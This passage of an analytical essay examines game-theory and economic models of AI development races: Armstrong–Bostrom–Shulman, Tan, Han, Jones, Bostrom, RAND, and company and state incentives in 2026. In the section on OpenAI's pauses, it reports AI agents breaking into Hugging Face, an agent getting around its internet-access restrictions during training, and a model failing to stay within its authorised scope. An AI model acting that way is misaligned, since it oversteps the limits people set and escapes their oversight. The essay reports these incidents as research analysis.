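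The same reader doubted that losing would be so terrible, since a rival would probably share many of the loser's values. The author agreed but noted that this doesn't change the threshold. Shared values may matter more than that reply suggests. The post assumes that disaster is equally likely with one racer or two, so joining a race adds no danger and is always the better choice. If a second racer makes disaster more likely, as in the game with d and D, a developer can have good reason to yield to a rival whose values it finds tolerable.

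Another reader proposed a game in which anyone who builds superintelligence kills everyone, so nobody has a reason to build it. In the post's basic model, this holds only if p is 100%, but the author accepted that it would hold for a wider range of p if the loser's AI could also cause the disaster.

Researchers disagree in similar ways about races between states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma, which it calls a central tenet of the case for racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the danger of a superintelligence race makes it a trust dilemma.

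### Once the rival is already racing

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion, because it starts from a race already under way. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, and each side loses 200 in a disaster. The side that deploys first can expect 50 − 100 − 10 = −60. The side that waits can expect −100, because it wins nothing and still faces the same risk of disaster. Deploying is better by 40, despite the expected loss. If each side would lose 2,000 instead, the expected values are −960 and −1,000, and deploying is still better by 40. The disaster harms both sides equally, so its size doesn't affect the comparison. Tan calls the range in which competitors deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

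Both sides would get 0 if neither deployed, but Tan deliberately excludes this possibility by treating the rival's acceleration as given. He contrasts his result with RAND's model of states in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In that model, both sides can still choose restraint, and restraint is stable if a disaster would be harmful enough. Tan's calculation is good evidence that fear of disaster alone won't stop a race between rivals who each assume the other will accelerate, but it doesn't show that they have to assume this.

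Tan also considers developers who believe they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose a company gives its own AI a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's 50%. By its own estimate, deploying first reduces the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. Tan calls the value of this reduction the "saviour premium". It is 20 if the company counts a disaster as a loss of 200, and 200 if it counts it as a loss of 2,000. The worse the company thinks a disaster would be, the more reason it has to hurry. Two rivals can both have this incentive, because each can believe it is the safer one.

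### Racing to the precipice

Real companies don't simply choose between racing and restraint. They decide how much care to give up for speed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the best-known model of this choice. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's safety matters. A team's own safe success is worth 1 to it, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe success 1 − e. The letter e stands for *enmity*, meaning how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. (In the two-company game, b plays the part of 1 − e.)

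Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. The result follows in four steps:

1. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the follower must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ.
2. If the follower overtakes, it can expect about s − Δ, the chance that its AI is safe.
3. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI is safe times the value of a rival's success.
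4. Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford safety of Δ/e and no more, up to the maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. With the same technology and lead, the risk falls to 60% at an enmity of 0.5 and to zero at 0.2. A leader takes large risks to stay ahead only when a hostile rival is close behind.

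With more teams, the leader is more likely to have a close rival. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the teams know each other's capabilities, and enmity is 1, then going from two teams to five shrinks the average gap between the top two from 1/3 to 1/6 and raises the average risk of disaster from 67% to 83%.

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information raises the risk too. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 2, which makes skill more important relative to cutting corners, and there are two teams with an enmity of 1:

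| What each team knows | Average risk of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that doesn't know its own or its rivals' capabilities has little reason to cut safety, because doing so adds danger in every case where it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting safety, and a leader that can see a strong rival cuts safety to stay ahead. However, if skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut safety.

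In two economic models from 2026, more competitors also mean more danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), splitting the same resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), adding laboratories raises the total risk in the cases calculated, even where each laboratory responds by doing less research. The three models agree partly because they all assume that speed helps a developer win.

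### How unsafe development spreads

The teams in these models work out their best strategy, whereas evolutionary game theory assumes only that developers tend to copy whoever does well. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated 100 developers who race in pairs. Unsafe developers move s times as fast as safe ones and take the whole prize from a safe rival, but they have a probability p of losing everything in a disaster.

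Suppose the prize is worth 1 per round of development at the safe speed, and is so large that other income hardly matters. Two safe developers get 0.5 each. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5) but has a 60% chance of losing the prize (p = 60%), an unsafe developer gets 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 against a safe one, who gets nothing. Two unsafe developers get 0.3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and unsafe development takes over the population even though everyone would be better off if all developed safely.

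In general, safety is better for the group if p is above 1 − 1/s, but it spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%, which gives three ranges:

- With a risk above 78%, developers choose safety by themselves and rules change little.
- Between 33% and 78%, safety would be better for the group but unsafe development spreads, so regulation helps.
- Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and also gives developers the higher average payoff. Rules that slow them down do harm, as the model measures it.

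From 67% upwards, the game between two developers is a trust dilemma, since an unsafe developer gets less than 0.5 against a safe one. Between 67% and 78%, unsafe development still spreads, because safe developers lose so badly to unsafe ones. So even if the post is right about which game the AI race is, developers who learn by imitation may end up racing.

The claim that regulation does harm when the risk of disaster is below 33% depends on whose welfare is counted. Han and colleagues measure social welfare as the developers' average payoff. A 30% risk may be acceptable if the disaster is a failed product, and they found similar results when the racers share the damage. But their calculation leaves out the people outside the race, who would suffer most of the harm from a pandemic or human extinction. A regulator who counted them would set the lower threshold far below 33%.

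The results also depend on how distant the prize is. If winning takes so many rounds that the income from each round matters more than the final prize, safe developers do well, including those who start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Where the risk is low, they may even lose out by being too cautious, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take more risks. The order of payoffs can also change over time. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a game on people in which two unsafe players do better than two safe ones in any single round, and only the accumulated risk of disaster turns the race into a dilemma.

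In these simulations, every developer can compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places them on networks instead. Arranging developers on a grid, where each competes with a few neighbours, made almost no difference to the amount of unsafe development. Unsafe development became much rarer on networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators could influence a whole industry through a small number of its members. This may well apply to the thousands of firms that build on AI models, but it is less promising for the few leading companies, which all compete directly with one another.

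### If the winner doesn't take everything

Most of these results assume a single prize. In Tan's example, where the prize is worth 100, the reason to deploy first disappears if the side that comes second receives 40% of it, because each side then expects −80 in either role. Developers could arrange this by promising in advance to share extreme profits, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model of Armstrong and colleagues to such promises. A rival that expects a share has less to fear from losing, which amounts to lower enmity.

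Gan estimates how much of the excess risk from racing comes from the contest for commercial leadership. In his model, laboratories also go too fast because each bears only part of the disaster risk that its speed adds. Three competing laboratories get from an automated coder to TED-AI in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that is best for all three together, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%. Removing the contest alone closes more than 90% of this gap in risk. The contest's share is smaller if it is removed second, and the average over both orders is 65%, or 44% if he assumes a 25% risk at full speed instead of 75%.

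These figures illustrate a mechanism and aren't measurements. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories in his model would choose that speed. The model therefore can't show that real companies race because of a prize. Its more useful result is that when one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway to that pace.

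Deploying first can also be a disadvantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to deploy too early, but can also lead them to wait while others take the risk of discovering the dangers. Today's market looks more like a series of small prizes than a single large one, because the leader keeps changing and firms that fall behind stay in business. An intelligence explosion could change that by making a short lead permanent. Developers who believe one is coming soon therefore have a stronger incentive to race, even if they are wrong.

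### If there is no finish line

A finish line also lets a company cheat just before the end without fearing its rival's response. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that never ends. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower pace. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

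Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 per unit of time, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profits grow faster by (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5. If the risk of disaster is a constant rate below 0.5, the extra growth is worth the danger and the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and a joint slowdown are equilibria, much as in a trust dilemma. Above 1, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains from a short pause even if its rival never slows down.

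In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races on. The loss is only 1.5%, but it is enough to deter a firm that doesn't expect its rival to slow down in response. Faster progress on safety, greater patience and higher risk all make a joint slowdown easier to sustain.

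The last of these results seems to contradict Tan's model, in which a larger disaster changes nothing. But Tan assumes the rival will deploy anyway, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can still influence each other. Their firms also count only their own lost profits, and would slow down more readily if they cared about other people's losses.

The older and newer models also differ on whether information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing a rival's strength raises the danger, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, secrecy raises it because a firm that hides its best AI systems can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. In the middle range of risk, a joint slowdown may hold only if the delay between building a system and deploying it is short enough. The results differ because teams that choose their safety level once can use information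 only to decide how much risk to take, while firms that keep adjusting can use it to check that the other side is keeping its word. AI companies release new systems every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits them better, at least until a company believes its next system will settle the race.

### If safety doesn't cost speed

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states as a fact that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. This is obvious for some safety measures, such as OpenAI's pause in training, which took time that rivals could use. But work that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to customers, so a company that wants to win has a reason to do it. The game-theory models apply to the remaining precautions, which guard against a disaster no customer has yet experienced.

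In Han and colleagues' model, a developer who gains just 1% in speed by ignoring safety finishes first and takes the whole prize. Unsafe development then spreads at any risk up to 67%, although safety is better for the group at any risk above 1%. Reducing how much safety slows developers therefore helps little as long as the first to finish takes everything.

Devoting more computing power to safety research may not make up for lost time either. The laboratories in Gan's model use 5% of their computing power for this research. A rule that raised the share to 25% but did not limit their speed would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, still far above the 4.1% under a common pace. This follows largely from Gan's assumption that five times the computing power makes safety research only 1.6 times as fast, while extra months always add knowledge. If extra computing power sped up safety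 research more than that, such a rule would reduce the risk further, and the companies would have less reason to agree on a speed limit.

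## What developers stand to gain and lose

When an AI company decides whether to launch a powerful model, most of the people whom a disaster would harm have no say in the decision and little share in the profits. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and a launch would add $100 billion to its value and bring everyone else $900 billion in benefits. If the launch goes wrong, the company loses everything and 800 million people die in a pandemic. Count each death as a loss of $1 million. (All these figures are invented.)

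The company breaks even at a 9% risk of disaster, since a 91% chance of being worth $1.1 trillion is worth about the $1 trillion it already has. Society stands to gain $1 trillion or lose $801 trillion, so it should refuse any risk above about one in 800. At any risk between those two figures, launching is a good bet for the company but a bad one for society. The company doesn't bear the cost of the deaths. If the disaster killed eight billion people instead, society's limit would fall to about one in 8,000, but the company's would stay at 9% because it can't lose more than everything it has.

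The people in charge could die too, which should make them more careful than their balance sheet would. But each of them has only one life to lose. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should still take riskier gambles than humanity should, and that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger. Imagine an executive who will launch at any risk below 10%, while humanity would do best to accept no more than 1%. At a risk of 20%, nobody launches. If safety researchers cut the risk to 8%, the executive goes ahead, and everyone faces an 8% risk instead of none. (In a race, of course, somebody might have launched at 20% anyway.)

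### How much risk faster growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculated how much risk of extinction people should accept if AI made them much richer. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. A year of life in the United States is worth around $250,000, or about six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing it is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should start using the AI. As they get richer, they value life more relative to further consumption, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year.

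How soon they reach that point depends on their risk aversion, which economists write as γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at γ = 3, a quarter as much. With γ = 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, the acceptable total risk is 2%. But if the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost starts at 12% of consumption, and nobody in the model should use the AI at all. Jones made up both annual risks for illustration, and nobody knows the real risk well enough to say which case applies.

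His second model treats the danger as a one-time risk at launch and calculates the highest risk worth taking. It also includes the possibility that AI halves the death rate from other causes, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, doubled lifespan | Unlimited consumption, same lifespan | Unlimited consumption, doubled lifespan |
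| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because well-being has a ceiling and the average American in the model is already six sevenths of the way to it. Jumping to the ceiling would justify a risk of 14% if the alternative were no growth. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half the benefit anyway, which reduces the justifiable risk to 7%.

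Extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year and adds a 1% chance of dying each year, so future life loses value at 2% a year. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5% and makes the future worth a third more. A 75% chance of that future is worth as much as a certain future at the current death rate, so longer lives alone would justify a risk of extinction of up to 25%.

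These limits apply when waiting can't reduce the risk further. Jones notes that delaying may be best while safety work continues, so a limit of 29% doesn't justify launching today at a 29% risk. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of humanity, because each individual faces the same risk in both cases. The limits would be lower for anyone who thinks extinction is worse because it also ends every future generation.

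The calculation assumes that everyone shares the gains and the danger equally, so the size of the population cancels out. In practice, developers may expect to gain more than other people. At γ = 2, someone who expects AI to double their own lifespan would accept a risk of up to 29%, compared with 4.9% for someone who expects only faster growth. Jones points out that extra consumption matters most to the poor, so if developers are willing to take bigger gambles than other people, they probably hope to gain something other than higher living standards.

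### Bostrom's argument for people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument from longer lives much further. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, because everybody now alive will die without a medical breakthrough and 170,000 people do so every day. His simplest version has three steps:

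1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left to live.
2. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing, and everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.
3. Launching it therefore raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97%.

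Nearly all of this depends on the second step. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same formula would give a limit of 33%.

In Bostrom's fuller models, developers can wait while safety improves. The best delay is usually a few years at most, though it is longer if people dislike gambling with their lives or care less about the distant future. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers would learn most once they could study the actual system. That plan requires a developer who can stop when the rewards for continuing are greatest.

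The models also seem to exaggerate the cost of a short delay. Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time, so a remaining life of 40 years implies that 2.5% of people die each year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose the risk at launch is 20%, and another year of safety work would cut it by a tenth, to 18%. The chance of success rises from 80% to 82%, which is a gain of 2.5% and only just pays for the deaths that Bostrom assumes. With the real death rate, it would pay to keep waiting until the risk had fallen to about 7%. (The advantage shrinks over a delay of decades, because the people now alive would grow older.)

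Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He doesn't ignore the interests of people now alive, and mentions his own chances, at 58, of reaching 65. In an online discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that counting life-years leaves out the preferences and values of ordinary people. Bostrom accepts much of this. He deliberately leaves out future generations and says his calculations do not by themselves support any policy.

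Another weakness of the comparison with surgery is that patients decide about their own operations, while here a few executives would decide for 8.3 billion people. Bostrom himself says that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young people who are content with their lives, so no date suits everybody. A developer who picks a date imposes a gamble on people who would refuse it, even if average life expectancy goes up.

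### What the companies and their staff want

The finances Anthropic had to disclose before selling shares to the public give it strong reasons to hurry. More than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of sales at its early-2026 pace, and it owes this money even if the business does badly. The company also warns in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

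The revenue figure shows why the companies talk about slowing down together. If Anthropic stopped releasing models for six months and its rivals did not, many customers would presumably switch. If all the companies stopped, customers would have nothing newer to buy, and each would lose much less.

Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) sees recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan, because the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. He also finds that the company is in little immediate trouble. It has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion, and had a positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. Its founders will keep most of the voting power after the share sale, and as a public benefit company, it can legally turn down profitable deals on safety grounds. Anthropic's leaders could therefore slow down for a while without bankrupting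 the company or losing their jobs. They would risk its market position, but that is a weaker reason not to slow down than bankruptcy or losing their jobs would be.

Scientific ambition is also an incentive, though financial accounts are less likely to show it. The New Yorker reported in 2015 that Bostrom had asked Geoffrey Hinton why he continued research that he expected governments to misuse, and Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Researchers with that motive might resent a pause even if it cost them no money.

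Many developers have also argued that someone worse would build the technology if they didn't. In September 2017, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create. He objected that the structure Musk wanted could make Musk himself the dictator, and he asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation.

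The email is good evidence that the founders' fear was sincere, since they expressed it in private and feared each other too, but it is no evidence that they were safer than DeepMind. Former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic, partly because they doubted how OpenAI handled safety. Distrust of existing developers helped create two more, and a race with more competitors tends to be more dangerous.

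The AI company employees who signed July's open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appealed to the US government instead of asking their own employers to stop, presumably because they thought no company would stop while the others went on. Many of them own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, which makes their request more credible.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This removes the promise when it would have mattered most, because developers are most tempted to cut corners in a close race. The company can argue that stopping alone in such a race would only let a less careful rival take the lead.

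In his September essay, Amodei also made restraint depend on others by asking the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. Nvidia sells chips to competing developers, so a joint slowdown could reduce its sales even if it protected every developer's position. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will not slow down alone.

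METR's findings give no sign that Anthropic slowed down that autumn, and it finished training one unreleased model in September or October. This shows that Amodei's appeal had little immediate effect on his own company. It doesn't make him a hypocrite, since some of that work must have begun before the essay and he had never promised to stop alone.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to ETV Bharat. The public statement may have been literally true,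 but Anthropic would have told readers more by writing "about two".

Anthropic's cuts to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) protect the company's lead and may also protect the public, since publishing a method for faster research would speed up everyone's work. If a regulator with a duty of secrecy asked for the evidence, the response would help distinguish these reasons, because a company that cared only about the public danger would have little reason to refuse.

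OpenAI gave the clearest examples of restraint. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and OpenAI announced a much wider pause for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic made a smaller sacrifice when it limited the release of Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* notes that this may have cost it revenue.

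These decisions are better evidence than essays because companies gave up time or money to make them, but they don't show that a company will hold back to protect strangers. OpenAI acted after incidents that had embarrassed it and exposed it to legal trouble, and a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. A harder test would be whether a company holds back a model that works and sells well but raises the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

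METR's report of 5 November came close to such a test for Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". In his first answer, Sam McCandlish promised that the company would report where it stood against that policy and take new steps on safety and security, but he did not commit to a slowdown. The company kept preparing to sell up to $64 billion of shares, and by the fourth day of its presentations investors had ordered roughly six times as many as were on offer.

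OpenAI also continued developing models. In November it published safety results for GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model it had shelved, so the pauses delayed its progress by weeks or months at most.

A company in a trust dilemma would behave in much this way, but so would one that was bluffing. A company that promises to slow down if everyone else does doesn't have to do anything until the others agree. Its promise is more credible if it helps make agreement possible, for example by letting evaluators tell its rivals whether it has slowed down. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators is a step toward this, though its redactions work against it.

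### Can liability, insurance and reputation close the gap?

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, up to the point where it runs out of money. The company in the first example could pay in full for an accident that cost $50 billion, so strict liability would give it a strong reason to prevent such accidents. After the pandemic, it could pay for barely a thousandth of the damage. Because it would already have lost everything, even unlimited legal liability would leave its break-even risk at 9%.

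Compulsory insurance would work earlier, because the company pays premiums before anything goes wrong. Insurers would also want to inspect the company's safety work. But a fair premium for a 1% chance of an $800 trillion loss is $8 trillion, eight times what the company is worth. Charging that much would effectively prevent the launch, while an insurer that could itself go bankrupt might charge far too little. Extinction would also leave nobody to file a claim, and no insurer could pay one that large.

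Courts could make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe as well as for the harm an accident actually caused. If one accident in 100,000 of a certain kind would turn into an $800 trillion catastrophe, a court could add $8 billion to the damages for each ordinary accident of that kind. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. But the judge would have to estimate the one-in-100,000 probability, and experts on AI risk disagree about such numbers by far more than a factor of ten. The method also fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

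Disclosing risks to investors helps a company defend itself if shareholders later claim that it hid a danger, but it gives other people no compensation and no vote. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's list of risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public. The list includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for them.

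Damage to its reputation can hurt a company even when no court penalizes it. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic tells investors that employees who joined for its safety mission could lose trust in its management, and that it may have to withdraw or retrain a model at great expense if dangerous abilities are discovered after release. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that such setbacks can decide who wins. A company that reaches advanced AI first but has one accident after another may end up behind a slower rival that manages its risks well.

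Jackson's argument gives developers a selfish reason for much ordinary safety work. It applies to accidents that happen often enough for customers to compare companies and are small enough for the companies to survive. If a risk has never caused an accident, customers can't tell a careful developer from a lucky one, and they may well buy from whichever has the newer model.

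## Why states might press ahead, and why they might not

A government can order the AI companies on its territory to slow down together. But governments have foreign rivals, and nobody can order every government to stop. Governments may also want powerful AI for reasons that companies don't have.

### Four reasons to want powerful AI

Being first to build very advanced AI matters most for military advantage. Some analysts fear that such AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or stop every missile the enemy fires. The enemy could then no longer retaliate after a nuclear attack, and might never get the chance to catch up.

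Economic strength depends much less on coming first. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide, and a country can gain part of that by using systems invented elsewhere. They also mention evidence that the United States concentrates on the most advanced models, while China may care more about spreading the use of AI.

A government that fears a rival's lead can feel pressure to hurry even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone. Scholars of international relations call this a *security dilemma*. One side arms to protect itself, the other sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe.

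*Regime security*, a government's interest in staying in power, can be a reason to speed up AI development or to slow it down. AI could help rulers watch and persuade their citizens. But a system that nobody controls, or one that makes a company stronger than the state, would threaten those rulers.

These reasons call for different remedies. Access to foreign AI would satisfy a country that mainly wants growth, but a country that fears attack would want proof that its rival had stopped.

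### The argument for racing

The case for racing has four premises:

1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage over all others.
2. The rival will not stop, whatever anyone else does.
3. Nobody can check whether a rival is keeping an agreement to slow down.
4. The risk of losing control of AI is tolerable, or at least better than losing to the rival.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued along these lines in 2024. Replies include *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote another reply, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, with Matthew Rendall in October 2026. The three risks are losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. Because this paper shares two authors with *Against racing to AGI*, the two are not independent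 support for each other.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts the first premise, arguing that states could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and his co-authors reply that speculating about this might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. Their reply is a reason to distrust Fearon's confidence, but it doesn't establish the premise. New weapons also take time to build, so a state that is six months ahead and needs two years to build its missile defence has to stay ahead for the whole two years.

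On the second premise, Rendall and his co-authors think it far from clear that China is racing towards superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to "US-associated actors", and they note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. A lack of public evidence does little to rule out a secret programme, and China could change course quickly. But the premise requires a rival that would race whatever the United States did. If China would race only because it believed the United States was racing, the premise would be false, although an American decision to race could make it look true.

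The third premise is stronger. Inspectors can count missiles but not capabilities, and tests of AI are often misleading. For now, they could watch the data centres and specialised chips that the largest training runs need. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which is a bigger problem for a permanent ban than for a pause of a few years. Some cooperation needs no inspectors at all. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a state that learns how to align one has a reason to share the method. (It may hesitate if the same method also makes the rival's AI more useful.)

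Aschenbrenner supported the fourth premise by arguing that a healthy lead reduces the risk, since the leader can use part of it to work on safety. This works only if the leader is willing to slow down, which is hard for a government that entered the race because it thought every month mattered. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative is to fall behind.

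It is also not enough for the leader to be careful, because another state could launch an unsafe system. Suppose five states could each launch a superintelligence, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging an unsafe system to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one launches an unsafe system is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*, because the least cautious actor decides for everyone.

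The first and fourth premises are also hard to reconcile. An AI strong enough to disarm a nuclear power would presumably be very hard for its makers to control. A weaker AI would be easier to control, but building it first would matter less. Katzke and Futerman call a race to superintelligence self-defeating.

### RAND's model of two countries

In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that diverts resources from reducing risk. One will develop AGI first and receive A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, the extra danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

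Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore adds (0.5 − x) × (A − B) to the expected prize and brings a loss of c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a trust dilemma, which the RAND researchers call a coordination game.

For example, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 20%, the gain is 0.3 × 60 = 18. The table shows what one country can expect.

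| Cost of the danger (c) | Both cautious | It alone accelerates | Only its rival accelerates | Both accelerate | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 70 | 78 | 42 | 60 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 70 | 58 | 22 | 40 | Trust dilemma |

In a second version, the race lasts many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn something from ordinary AI progress. Each country keeps to one pace throughout. In the first row, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 8 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, joint caution is stable if it earns each country at least 0.9 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 8 more per round. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI comes closer.

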